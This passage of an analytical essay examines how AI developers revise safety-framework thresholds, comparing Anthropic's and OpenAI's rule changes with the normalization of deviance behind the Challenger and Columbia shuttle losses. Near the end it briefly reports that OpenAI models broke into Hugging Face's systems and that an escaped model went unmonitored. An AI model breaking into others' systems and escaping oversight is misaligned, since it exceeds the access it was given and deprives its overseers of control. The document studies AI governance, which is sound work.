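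The new version's thresholds also covered only chemical and biological weapons, where the 2024 ones had included radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic justified the rewrite with its argument about competition. It conceded that no careful developer had yet had to pause alone while others carried on, but thought this likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

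In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a good defence if the exception applied, because Anthropic had stated it in advance. It is arguable whether the exception did apply. By December 2025, eight developers had published conditions for halting development, though these varied in strength and none of the companies had to keep them. Karnofsky also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself more tightly than it had.

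A threshold was also getting close. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, which was full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

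Removing the lower threshold changed less than it might seem. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the most pressing risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had already promised to write such reports for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 requires a similar analysis in regular risk reports. But without the threshold, Anthropic no longer had to tell the public when its models could do the job of a junior researcher, a warning that would have been unusually easy to understand.

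### Three wordings of the research threshold

Anthropic then rewrote the remaining research threshold twice in just over four months.

| Version | What has to happen | Baseline | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | A model could fit two years of progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | No condition |
| 3.1 | Anthropic observes or expects doubled progress | Pace expected without significant AI help | Could accelerate further |
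| 3.4 | Same as 3.1 | That pace, and the fastest extended pace seen without such help | Seems likely to accelerate further |

Version 3.1 also added the condition that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, and the second route, which is replacing the whole research staff. Version 3.4 kept both.

Anthropic said it made the April change because readers couldn't tell whether a doubling meant faster progress or more productive researchers. On its website, Anthropic called the update minor and said it did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it said that rewriting this threshold involved "some substantive changes". The changelog is more accurate, because version 3.1 replaced a fixed historical period with an estimate of how fast progress would be without AI. Anthropic was then moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, a jump that Mowshowitz describes as worth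 several release cycles.

The July change made the threshold harder to cross. Let $r$ be the present pace of progress, $r_0$ the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, and $r_{\max}$ its fastest extended pace before AI was a significant help. The condition on the pace went from

$$r \geq 2r_0 \quad\text{to}\quad r \geq 2\max(r_0, r_{\max})$$

Because the July condition uses the larger of two rates, any pace that meets it also meets the April condition, but the reverse isn't true. If progress without AI would have slowed to 8 points a year on some index, and the fastest earlier pace was 12, the April wording requires 16 points a year and the July wording requires 24. Changing "could" to "seems likely" also made the threshold harder to meet.

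Anthropic explained that people had asked about cases where the pace of progress stayed steady only because AI kept it from slowing. It decided not to count these cases because it wanted the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". This reason is coherent and has some support in the February wording, which had compared progress with an actual historical period. On that view, Anthropic was partly correcting a mistake it had made in April. But the fastest run is a harder test than the average of 2018 to 2024 would be.

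The change took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report. In the private version of that report, Anthropic put its acceleration just below two. If it thought progress would otherwise have slowed, the April wording would have given a higher figure, quite possibly above two. Anthropic has not published the two baselines, so readers can't tell whether the new wording changed the result.

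Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who had to be given access to the unredacted report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic had good security reasons for this, particularly as it was growing. But it also relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare the two versions.

### A narrower and wider weapons threshold

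In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered a model that could significantly help people such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. The new wording covers only a model that can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team using the model would have to be able to do the whole job, from design to dissemination, without recruiting the leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred.

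The only reason Anthropic gave was that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". The revision is stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 as well as far worse ones. It also sets the baseline as a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so newer models can't raise it.

Fewer kinds of help count toward the new threshold. A model that let an expert team work five times as fast, without replacing any of them, could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Mowshowitz thinks replacing a specialist is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

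In another risk report that summer, Anthropic listed the changes to both the weapons and the research thresholds near the start, where they were easy to find. But it did not show how the July models would have fared under the earlier wordings, which would have been the most useful addition.

### OpenAI's dropped category

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, a day before releasing its o3 and o4-mini models. The 2023 version tracked risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The new version removed persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

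It also set criteria for which risks to track. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be either immediate or impossible to repair. Persuasion fits these criteria badly, since a misleading political message usually does limited harm and people can answer it. But OpenAI had rated several earlier models as Medium for persuasion, one level below the level that would have blocked their release under the old framework. After the revision, OpenAI no longer had to find out whether its next model had reached that level. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation later that year.

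The revision also replaced the autonomy category with a narrower one for AI that improves itself, and moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics. As a result, OpenAI had no threshold for the kind of autonomy that became important in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A category that seems unnecessary when a developer drops it can later matter for a rule the developer kept. OpenAI decided in August 2026 to rewrite the framework, so it can reconsider these choices.

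### Clauses that depend on rivals

The April 2025 revision also allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Other developers have similar clauses, which differ a lot in how much they allow.

| Developer and version | What rivals do | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a High or Critical model with weaker safeguards | Lower its safeguards, on conditions |
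| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Don't adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | Already make the same harm possible | Leave the risk out of account |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Are close behind, and at least one lacks strong safeguards | Continue without a duty to delay |

OpenAI's clause is the most careful of the four. Before lowering its safeguards, the company must confirm the rival's release, announce the change publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. Even so, the least careful company sets the level of safeguards that everyone else may approach, and OpenAI has not promised to raise its own again if that company improves.

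Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that adopting them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI, it did not say how far behind the others would have to be. Meta's clause takes effect without any decision to loosen the framework. The framework counts only harms that Meta's own model would uniquely make possible, so a risk no longer counts once a rival's model can do the same damage. This is a particular problem for Meta's downloadable models, because nobody can recall them after release, while a rival can still restrict access to a model it runs itself.

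Under Anthropic's clause, whether it must delay depends on what it can know about its competitors. It promises to delay when it is clearly in the lead. It also promises to match the safeguards of rivals that have highly capable models or soon will, and to delay until it can, but only if it has strong evidence that all of those rivals can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Without that evidence, it has no duty to delay, so uncertainty about rivals favours going ahead. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it might still pause in other circumstances. Eadicicco reports that its release pause of November 2026 was meant to let its safety and security work keep up.

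### Would pausing alone help?

Anthropic's argument about rivals could be right, depending on how much a pause would raise the rivals' risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and two careless ones have a 3% chance each. If all three carry on, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6.9%. If the careful one stops and nothing else changes, it falls to 5.9%. But the pause might send customers and researchers to the careless developers, or prevent useful safety research. If that raised each rival's risk from 3% to just over 3.5%, pausing would make a catastrophe more likely.

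That is a small increase, so the argument is strong when the careful developer's own models are fairly safe, which is also when there is least reason to pause. It gets weaker as those models become more dangerous. If the careful developer's risk is also 3%, its pause cuts the total from 8.7% to 5.9%, and each rival's risk would have to rise to about 4.5% to cancel the benefit. A model past a danger threshold is much more likely to resemble this second case, unless its safeguards are very good.

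Neither calculation includes how a pause would affect governments and other developers. A company that stopped and explained why might persuade some of them to act, or might only show that stopping is expensive. Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate how much the risk from its rivals would rise if it paused, although the argument depends on that.

### Honouring a threshold that now looks wrong

Mowshowitz wrote in August 2026 that he takes the frameworks seriously but no longer literally. He predicts that developers will change or ignore a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly. He also expects a developer to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it technically falls short but is obviously dangerous in the way the threshold tried to measure. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about what to release.

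He nevertheless wants developers to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. People who are rushing to release a model will come up with rationalisations. A developer that keeps a promise to its own disadvantage also sets an example for the others. If a developer acts only when it independently agrees that the danger is real, the threshold adds nothing to the judgement it would have made anyway.

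Mowshowitz accepts that rules should sometimes become more lenient. If developers could never loosen a rule, they would have to make it loose from the start. Anthropic, for example, was unsure in 2023 which abilities would be dangerous, and chose self-replication as a trigger partly to have something in place. If it had expected to be stuck with that choice forever, it would have had good reason to pick a much higher level, or to set no threshold at all. Mowshowitz demands that the bar for changing a rule be much higher than it is now, especially when a decision is pending, and that developers accept some real drawbacks from rules they have come to think are foolish.

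The harm done by keeping a rule in force while the board reconsiders a threshold depends on what the rule requires. Adding filters to a harmless model for two months does little harm. Stopping all training for two months does much more, and a company that did it for a reason nobody believed in might find it harder to get support for the next pause. So a developer has a better case for an early exception to a rule that would stop its work than to one that only requires filters or tighter security. When Anthropic made the insider exclusion in May 2025, keeping the old standard would have done little harm if the company could have met it within a few weeks, and much more if it couldn't.

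### Testing whether a revision is legitimate

Five questions help to separate a fair revision from a convenient one. Did the developer make the revision before knowing the result? Did new evidence prompt it? Was the developer as willing to tighten the rule as to loosen it? Did it publish the old and new texts with the changes marked? Did someone with no stake in the release approve the revision? A revision can fail all five tests and still be correct, but the answers help outsiders decide how far to trust it when they can't check the reasoning.

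| Question | Insider exclusion (version 2.2) | Research threshold (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result? | Probably not | Unclear |
| New evidence? | None cited | A new question, no new data cited |
| Open to tightening? | No | Not for this threshold |
| Redline? | Yes | Yes |
| Disinterested approval? | Only in part | Only in part |

The insider exclusion was badly timed. Anthropic made the change eight days before the release, when it must have had a good idea of how the model had performed and which safeguards it might need. The change affected only the safeguards, so Anthropic could not have used it to deny that the model was dangerous. Anthropic did go on to apply ASL-3, but with weaker security than it had described two months earlier. A short delay to the exclusion would have answered most of the objection. Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under the old standard, or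 said openly that it did not yet meet that standard, and then argued for the change when no launch depended on it.

For the research threshold, "before the result" is hard to define because the pace of progress isn't measured on a single test day. Anthropic had been tracking it since at least February, and each new model added data, so by July the company must have had some idea of which way the figures were going. It could have addressed this by publishing the result under both wordings. If the two results agreed, the timing of the revision wouldn't have mattered.

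Anthropic does well at publishing its revisions. Anthropic (2026) links to a redline for each version from 3.1 to 3.4, and the company also published one for version 2.2. The company's list has none for version 3.0, which changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, but a table setting each old commitment beside its replacement would have shown the changes.

The approval process for revisions is a weaker point. At Anthropic, changes to the policy are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also decide whether the company's risk assessments are good enough to go ahead. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is more independent but can't block a revision. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, although Mowshowitz notes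 that it didn't do so for the August one.

Events after July count in Anthropic's favour. The November determination reported by Zinner came under the narrower wording, which may have delayed it but didn't prevent it. Anthropic didn't then revise the threshold again. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

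## How organisations come to accept warning signs

When a developer rewrites a threshold, anyone can compare the new text with the old one and see when it changed. Organisations can also loosen a standard without rewriting it, by making one defensible decision after another until they accept a danger they would have refused at the start. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated departures from its own standard as acceptable. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

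Vaughan's book on the accident, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejected the usual explanation, that NASA's managers knowingly took a chance to keep to their schedule. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes starting the research with that explanation and abandoning it in the thirteenth month. The three most controversial "rule violations" turned out, on Vaughan's reading of the files, to be actions that followed NASA's rules. The files also showed the same sequence of decisions, repeated from flight to flight:

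1. Inspectors find damage that the designers had not expected.
2. Officials formally recognise it as a possible danger.
3. Engineers review it, using tests and calculations.
4. Officials declare the risk acceptable.
5. The shuttle flies, and its safe return becomes evidence for the next review.

Each review now compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted instead of with the original design, so the standard could change a lot without anyone deciding to change it.

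### The O-rings, 1977 to 1985

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings in each joint, a primary and a backup, kept the burning gas inside. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected any hot gas to touch the rings.

The first bad sign came in a 1977 pressure test, when the joints between the booster segments opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol had calculated that they would close tighter under pressure. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design, but Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems. The shuttle began flying in 1981, and the damage appeared on its second flight.

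| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol concluded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings | Acceptable, because a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed a primary ring, and heat had reached its backup | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
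| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and its backup had eroded | A launch constraint, then waivers |

The 1984 decision relied on a safety margin of only about 5%, based on Thiokol's calculation that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. Later tests raised the demonstrated limit to 0.125 inches, but the nozzle ring from April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joints, NASA should have suspected it was wrong for the others too.

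Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, answered that the ring had never been capable of sealing, and that putty in the joint had hidden the fault from the leak check before launch. A check at higher pressure would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring, but it would also leave holes through which jets of hot gas could reach the good ones. As NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

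In July 1985, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, so that flight had no waiver on record.

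### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit, well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in the fraction of a second after ignition. In their laboratory tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

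In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any earlier flight. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Marshall's George Hardy was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a flight, and witnesses remembered him asking whether he should wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty minutes. One of them, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When Thiokol's managers rejoined the call, they recommended launching.

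Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." In the terms used for AI thresholds, the managers had replaced the usual rule-out standard with a rule-in standard. Nobody could have met the new standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, noted that even on the day of the accident five of Challenger's joints did not fail.

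The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Those on the call compared only the flights that had suffered damage. One of the worst had launched at 53°F and another at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights to the comparison. Of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or warmer, three had damage in the joints between segments, while all four launched at 63°F or colder did. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a one in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included the four coldest.

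That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure in those joints. Among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, damage appeared on all four cold ones and two of the eleven warmer ones. That pattern would occur by luck about one time in 90, so the evidence is still strong. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F when it launched, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight.

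### Three causes

Vaughan gives three causes for the long acceptance of the damage. The first is the culture of the work group, the managers and engineers closest to the boosters. Over repeated decisions, they came to share the belief that the joints were safe enough. The engineers who opposed the launch had prepared the charts that justified earlier launches, and before the teleconference there was little sign of reckless managers overruling careful engineers.

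The second cause is the "culture of production". Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget and judged the shuttle by its efficiency, and engineers learn early in their careers to expect compromises between safety, cost and schedule. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster without a parachute sank and NASA had to pay for a new one, while eroded rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

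Vaughan calls the third cause structural secrecy, meaning that information about the danger got lost on its way through the organisation even when nobody was hiding it. Reviewers at the lowest level argued for a day over thick packs of charts, while those at the top got two pages and ten minutes. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis that discussed temperature became a single chart that did not mention it. Outside safety inspectors visited rarely and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

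The signals were also harder to interpret as they arrived one at a time than they are in a table. Some flights after a repair showed no damage, so the repair seemed to have worked. Other damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur. Once damage became common, people stopped finding it remarkable.

In Vaughan's account, nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Feynman had called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette" and was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. Before the first flight, NASA had written a procedure for accepting the remaining risks, since it could not make an experimental vehicle completely safe. A waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after extra review. PSNet (2005), a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, summarises Vaughan's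 book as describing a culture that "minimized, explained away, or out-and-out dismissed" unwanted results. That makes NASA sound more careless than Vaughan found it, because the engineers did a great deal of analysis and were persuaded by it.

### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) attributes the loss to a large piece of insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Sixteen days later, as Columbia returned to the atmosphere, hot gas entered through the resulting hole and the shuttle broke up.

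The foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and that NASA had repeatedly defined this as an acceptable risk without properly analysing the hazard. The programme's manager said after the accident, "We were comfortable with it." While Columbia was in orbit, worried engineers asked for detailed satellite pictures of the wing. Managers refused, having concluded without adequate data that the damage could be repaired after landing.

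Columbia is good evidence that the problem did not depend on a few people at Marshall, since most of the people involved were different. Vaughan had also ended the 1996 book by predicting another accident. But the board's agreement with Vaughan's theory was not fully independent, because Vaughan testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report.

### Two related theories

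The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar movement in 1997 that does not depend on any particular culture. He pictured work inside a space with three edges: bankruptcy, overloaded staff and an accident. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first edge, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both efforts push the work towards the third, which nobody can see clearly until they cross it. Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, studied how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He used the term practical drift for the way local habits slowly separate from written procedure. Each unit's shortcuts work well enough alone but become dangerous when units must suddenly rely on each other and each assumes the others are following the rules. For AI developers, Snook's theory would predict that staff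 stop doing what the framework requires, while Vaughan's would predict that they follow it faithfully as its meaning changes. An outside audit of whether a company followed its procedures could catch the first problem but would probably miss the second.

### How well does Vaughan's explanation hold up?

Hindsight makes any accident look easier to foresee than it was. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) notes that warning signals become "painfully clear" afterwards. Vaughan criticises the Commission for this kind of hindsight, because it examined risk charts for the boosters but not for other parts. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters, meaning that their failure could cause a catastrophe. Suppose 35 of them had a recurring fault that NASA had accepted, and one of those faults destroyed a shuttle. Someone who had warned about all 35 would have been right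 once and wrong 34 times.

The same problem affects Vaughan's theory, because researchers looking for normalised deviance usually start with a disaster and work backwards. Many organisations relax a rule, find that nothing bad happens and are right to carry on, as the original rule may have been stricter than necessary. Vaughan treats the gradual acceptance of anomalies as part of all change. If it is, finding it does little to predict an accident. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, calling it a "negative case" because the system mostly gets things right (Vaughan, 2024). A fuller test would also need groups that accepted repeated anomalies and came to no harm, to see how often acceptance leads to disaster.

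Success is weak evidence too. Even if all the flights had been alike, 24 without a loss would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 12%. The flights actually differed, and a safe return at 70°F was little evidence of what would happen at 31°F. NASA could reasonably learn from experience, but it needed to understand why the rings were eroding before it could tell which experience was relevant.

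Vaughan's treatment of managerial pressure is less convincing. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Lund changed his recommendation within about an hour, without any new measurements. Vaughan replies that pressure worked mainly through shared habits of thought, and that NASA often delayed launches. It had already delayed Challenger three times, and the engineers who opposed this launch had once caused a two-month delay.

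The witnesses also differ. Vaughan reports that the Commission called the seven engineers who had opposed the launch to testify, but none of the other eight. Roger Boisjoly, who objected most strongly, testified that he never heard an engineer speak in favour of launching. Both accounts can be true if the other eight kept quiet. Boisjoly told Vaughan that the book made the engineers "sound like puppets". His complaint has some merit, since he and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting after others had stopped.

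The claim that nobody broke the rules is also disputable. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA's reporting rules required managers to tell the level above about launch constraints, and apparently nobody did so for this one. Under a 1980 letter from Marshall, a constraint lasted until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Nozzle rings eroded on four of the six flights with waivers. Mulloy could reply, in a fair example of normalization, that the problem was the seal failure, which the new leak check was meant to prevent, and that NASA had already accepted ordinary erosion.

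Vaughan's theory explains the decisions made from 1981 to 1985 well. It only partly explains the decision on the night before the launch, because by then some engineers had recognised the danger and said so, and people with authority over them wanted a different answer.

### Does the pattern fit AI developers?

AI developers share several of the conditions that Vaughan describes. They have released one model after another without a catastrophe, which makes it natural to treat the previous release as proof that the next one is safe. They mostly judge the risk themselves, and they work to a schedule. In March 1983, less than a week before a shuttle launch, a NASA official signed the waiver that let the shuttle fly without a reliable backup ring. Two other officials said the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection. Anthropic relaxed a security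 requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so to let the release go ahead, either.

Something like structural secrecy also occurs in AI development. When Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, its doubts about this conclusion appeared only in the private version, much as the mention of temperature disappeared when NASA's 18 pages were condensed into one chart. Anthropic left the doubts out on purpose, while NASA's reviewers were mainly trying to be brief, but in both cases the final readers were unaware of the missing information.

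AI differs in having few settled standards to depart from. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and elected representatives and regulators helped decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have taken over that decision because no public body has made it. They focus mainly on military AI, but the point also applies to safety frameworks.

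Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compare developers' thresholds for hacking and find no authoritative set that everyone accepts. The AI company Magic sets its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Microsoft's threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" and Amazon's to "material uplift", where uplift means extra help for an attacker. An inspector could measure O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch and compare it with the last flight's. Nobody can measure "meaningful" uplift that way, so an AI developer's standard could slip without anyone noticing. For the same reason, critics can easily accuse a developer of letting its standard slip when it has only clarified what it always meant.

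AI developers also have little physical theory of failure. Thiokol's model of erosion was wrong, but definite enough for a measurement to refute it. When gas removed 0.171 inches of a ring that should have lost 0.090 at most, Mulloy at least recognised that something new had happened, and imposed the launch constraint. AI developers have no comparable formula for how much a chatbot can help a novice before an attack becomes likely. A surprising test score therefore contradicts much less, and a developer can explain it away more easily.

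Rapid change in AI makes past success a weaker argument for safety than it was for the shuttle. NASA flew much the same booster 24 times, so its past flights were relevant to the next one, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had. But normalization takes time and repetition, so a developer that replaces its models, tests and staff every few months has less chance to grow used to one particular fault. It may still grow used to releasing models that it does not fully understand.

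Public dissent is the difference that most favours the AI companies. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management of "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo that the public learned of only after the accident. Critics, outside evaluators and sometimes their own staff argue with AI developers in public before anything has gone wrong, as in the disputes with METR. This makes it harder for a company to believe sincerely that everyone agrees with it. But if critics object to every release and no disaster follows, the company may learn to discount the objections, just as NASA's engineers learned to expect erosion.

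The record so far only partly fits Vaughan's theory. If Anthropic had simply become used to danger, its published risk ratings should have stayed level or fallen as time passed without its models causing a catastrophe. Instead, the company raised them in August 2026. Vaughan's work is better at explaining how honest people could gradually come to accept warning signs than at showing that any given company has done so.

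### Marginal risk as a moving baseline

Developers could repeat the O-ring sequence almost exactly if they judge each model by its marginal risk, meaning only the risk it adds beyond existing models and tools. Amazon's threshold for hacking, as listed in Jackson and colleagues' table, counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include other AI models, every release raises the amount of help the next model must give to cross the threshold.

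Suppose novices attempting some attack succeed 2% of the time with the tools of 2021. A developer may release a model only if it adds no more than three percentage points to the success rate, and each new model adds two.

| Release | Novices' success rate | Added to what is already available | Added to the 2021 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
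| Third | 8% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Tenth | 22% | 2 points | 20 points |

Measured against what is already available, no release ever crosses the threshold. Measured against 2021, the second one does. In general, if $R_0$ is the starting level and each release may add up to $d$, the rule allows a risk after $n$ releases of

$$R_n = R_0 + nd$$

which has no upper limit short of certainty. The releases need not come from one company. Several rivals can take turns, each truthfully reporting that its own model added little.

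NASA's reviewers made the same kind of comparison when they asked whether new damage was within their "experience base", which grew with every damaged flight that returned safely. AI developers have partly avoided this problem by keeping some of their baselines fixed, as OpenAI did with the tools of 2021. Anthropic still uses a moving baseline when it compares a new internal model with the last risk report to decide whether the model needs covering before the next regular report. A series of small increases could escape that test, but only until the next regular report.

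Marginal risk is nonetheless the right measure for some decisions. If a model that anyone can download already gives novices an 8% chance of success, holding back a new model that offers the same 8% does not protect anyone, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. It also deprives scientists and security staff of a useful tool. The developer should judge the new model by the difference its release would make. Using a fixed baseline would wrongly attribute to the new model a danger that already exists and would remain if it were withheld.

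The argument works only if the same people can get the same help elsewhere, at a similar cost and with similar reliability. A rival's model with strong filters is not equivalent to an unfiltered model, even if both get the same test score. The developer also needs evidence about the alternative, but it often knows much less about a rival's model than about its own.

Even then, marginal risk does not show how much danger is acceptable overall. If four companies each offer an equally dangerous model, and any one of the models is enough for an attacker, each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own would change nothing while the other three remain. The four marginal risks add up to zero, yet the companies are together responsible for all of the danger, which would disappear if they all withdrew their models. Regulators, or companies negotiating an industry agreement, therefore have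 to consider the total risk, even when each company is right about its own marginal risk.

The argument is weakest when a developer compares a new model with its own previous one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters to it or switch it off. If the old model has turned out to be more dangerous than the company first thought, and the new one is only slightly worse, the company has a reason to restrict both.

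## Thresholds that developers acted on

After unwelcome findings about their own models, Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and its next model in November 2026, and OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026. These cases are the best evidence against the view that developers will explain away their warnings, though in some the company gave up less than its announcement suggested.

### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

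Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested whether it could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Only the biology results were worrying. In one trial, Anthropic asked volunteers to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model had crossed its threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

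Anthropic could have used the large gap between a written plan and a working weapon as an excuse to say that it was unproven that the threshold had been crossed, and kept the old safeguards. Few outsiders could have shown that it was wrong.

The main new safeguard was a set of filters on dangerous exchanges. Early in 2025, Anthropic reported that a research version of these filters increased computing use by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. It expected a moderate overhead for Opus 4. Anthropic also tightened security, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights.

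The filters on Opus 4 blocked only a narrow range of weapons-related material, so most uses were unaffected. Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public without pausing any training, and on the same day released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the old safeguards.

Anthropic honoured this threshold. Its policy required safeguards rather than a halt, and Anthropic applied them, although it had relaxed one of the security requirements eight days earlier. It had been working on the filters for months, so they were ready when the test results came in. If they hadn't been, Anthropic would have had to delay its best model, and the threshold would have been harder to honour.

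### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI faced a more expensive decision in August 2026, a few weeks after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved in the break-in.

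On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models above High.

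If a model reached the Critical level, the framework in force required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards and security standards that such a model would need. OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework in April 2025, a gap that the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

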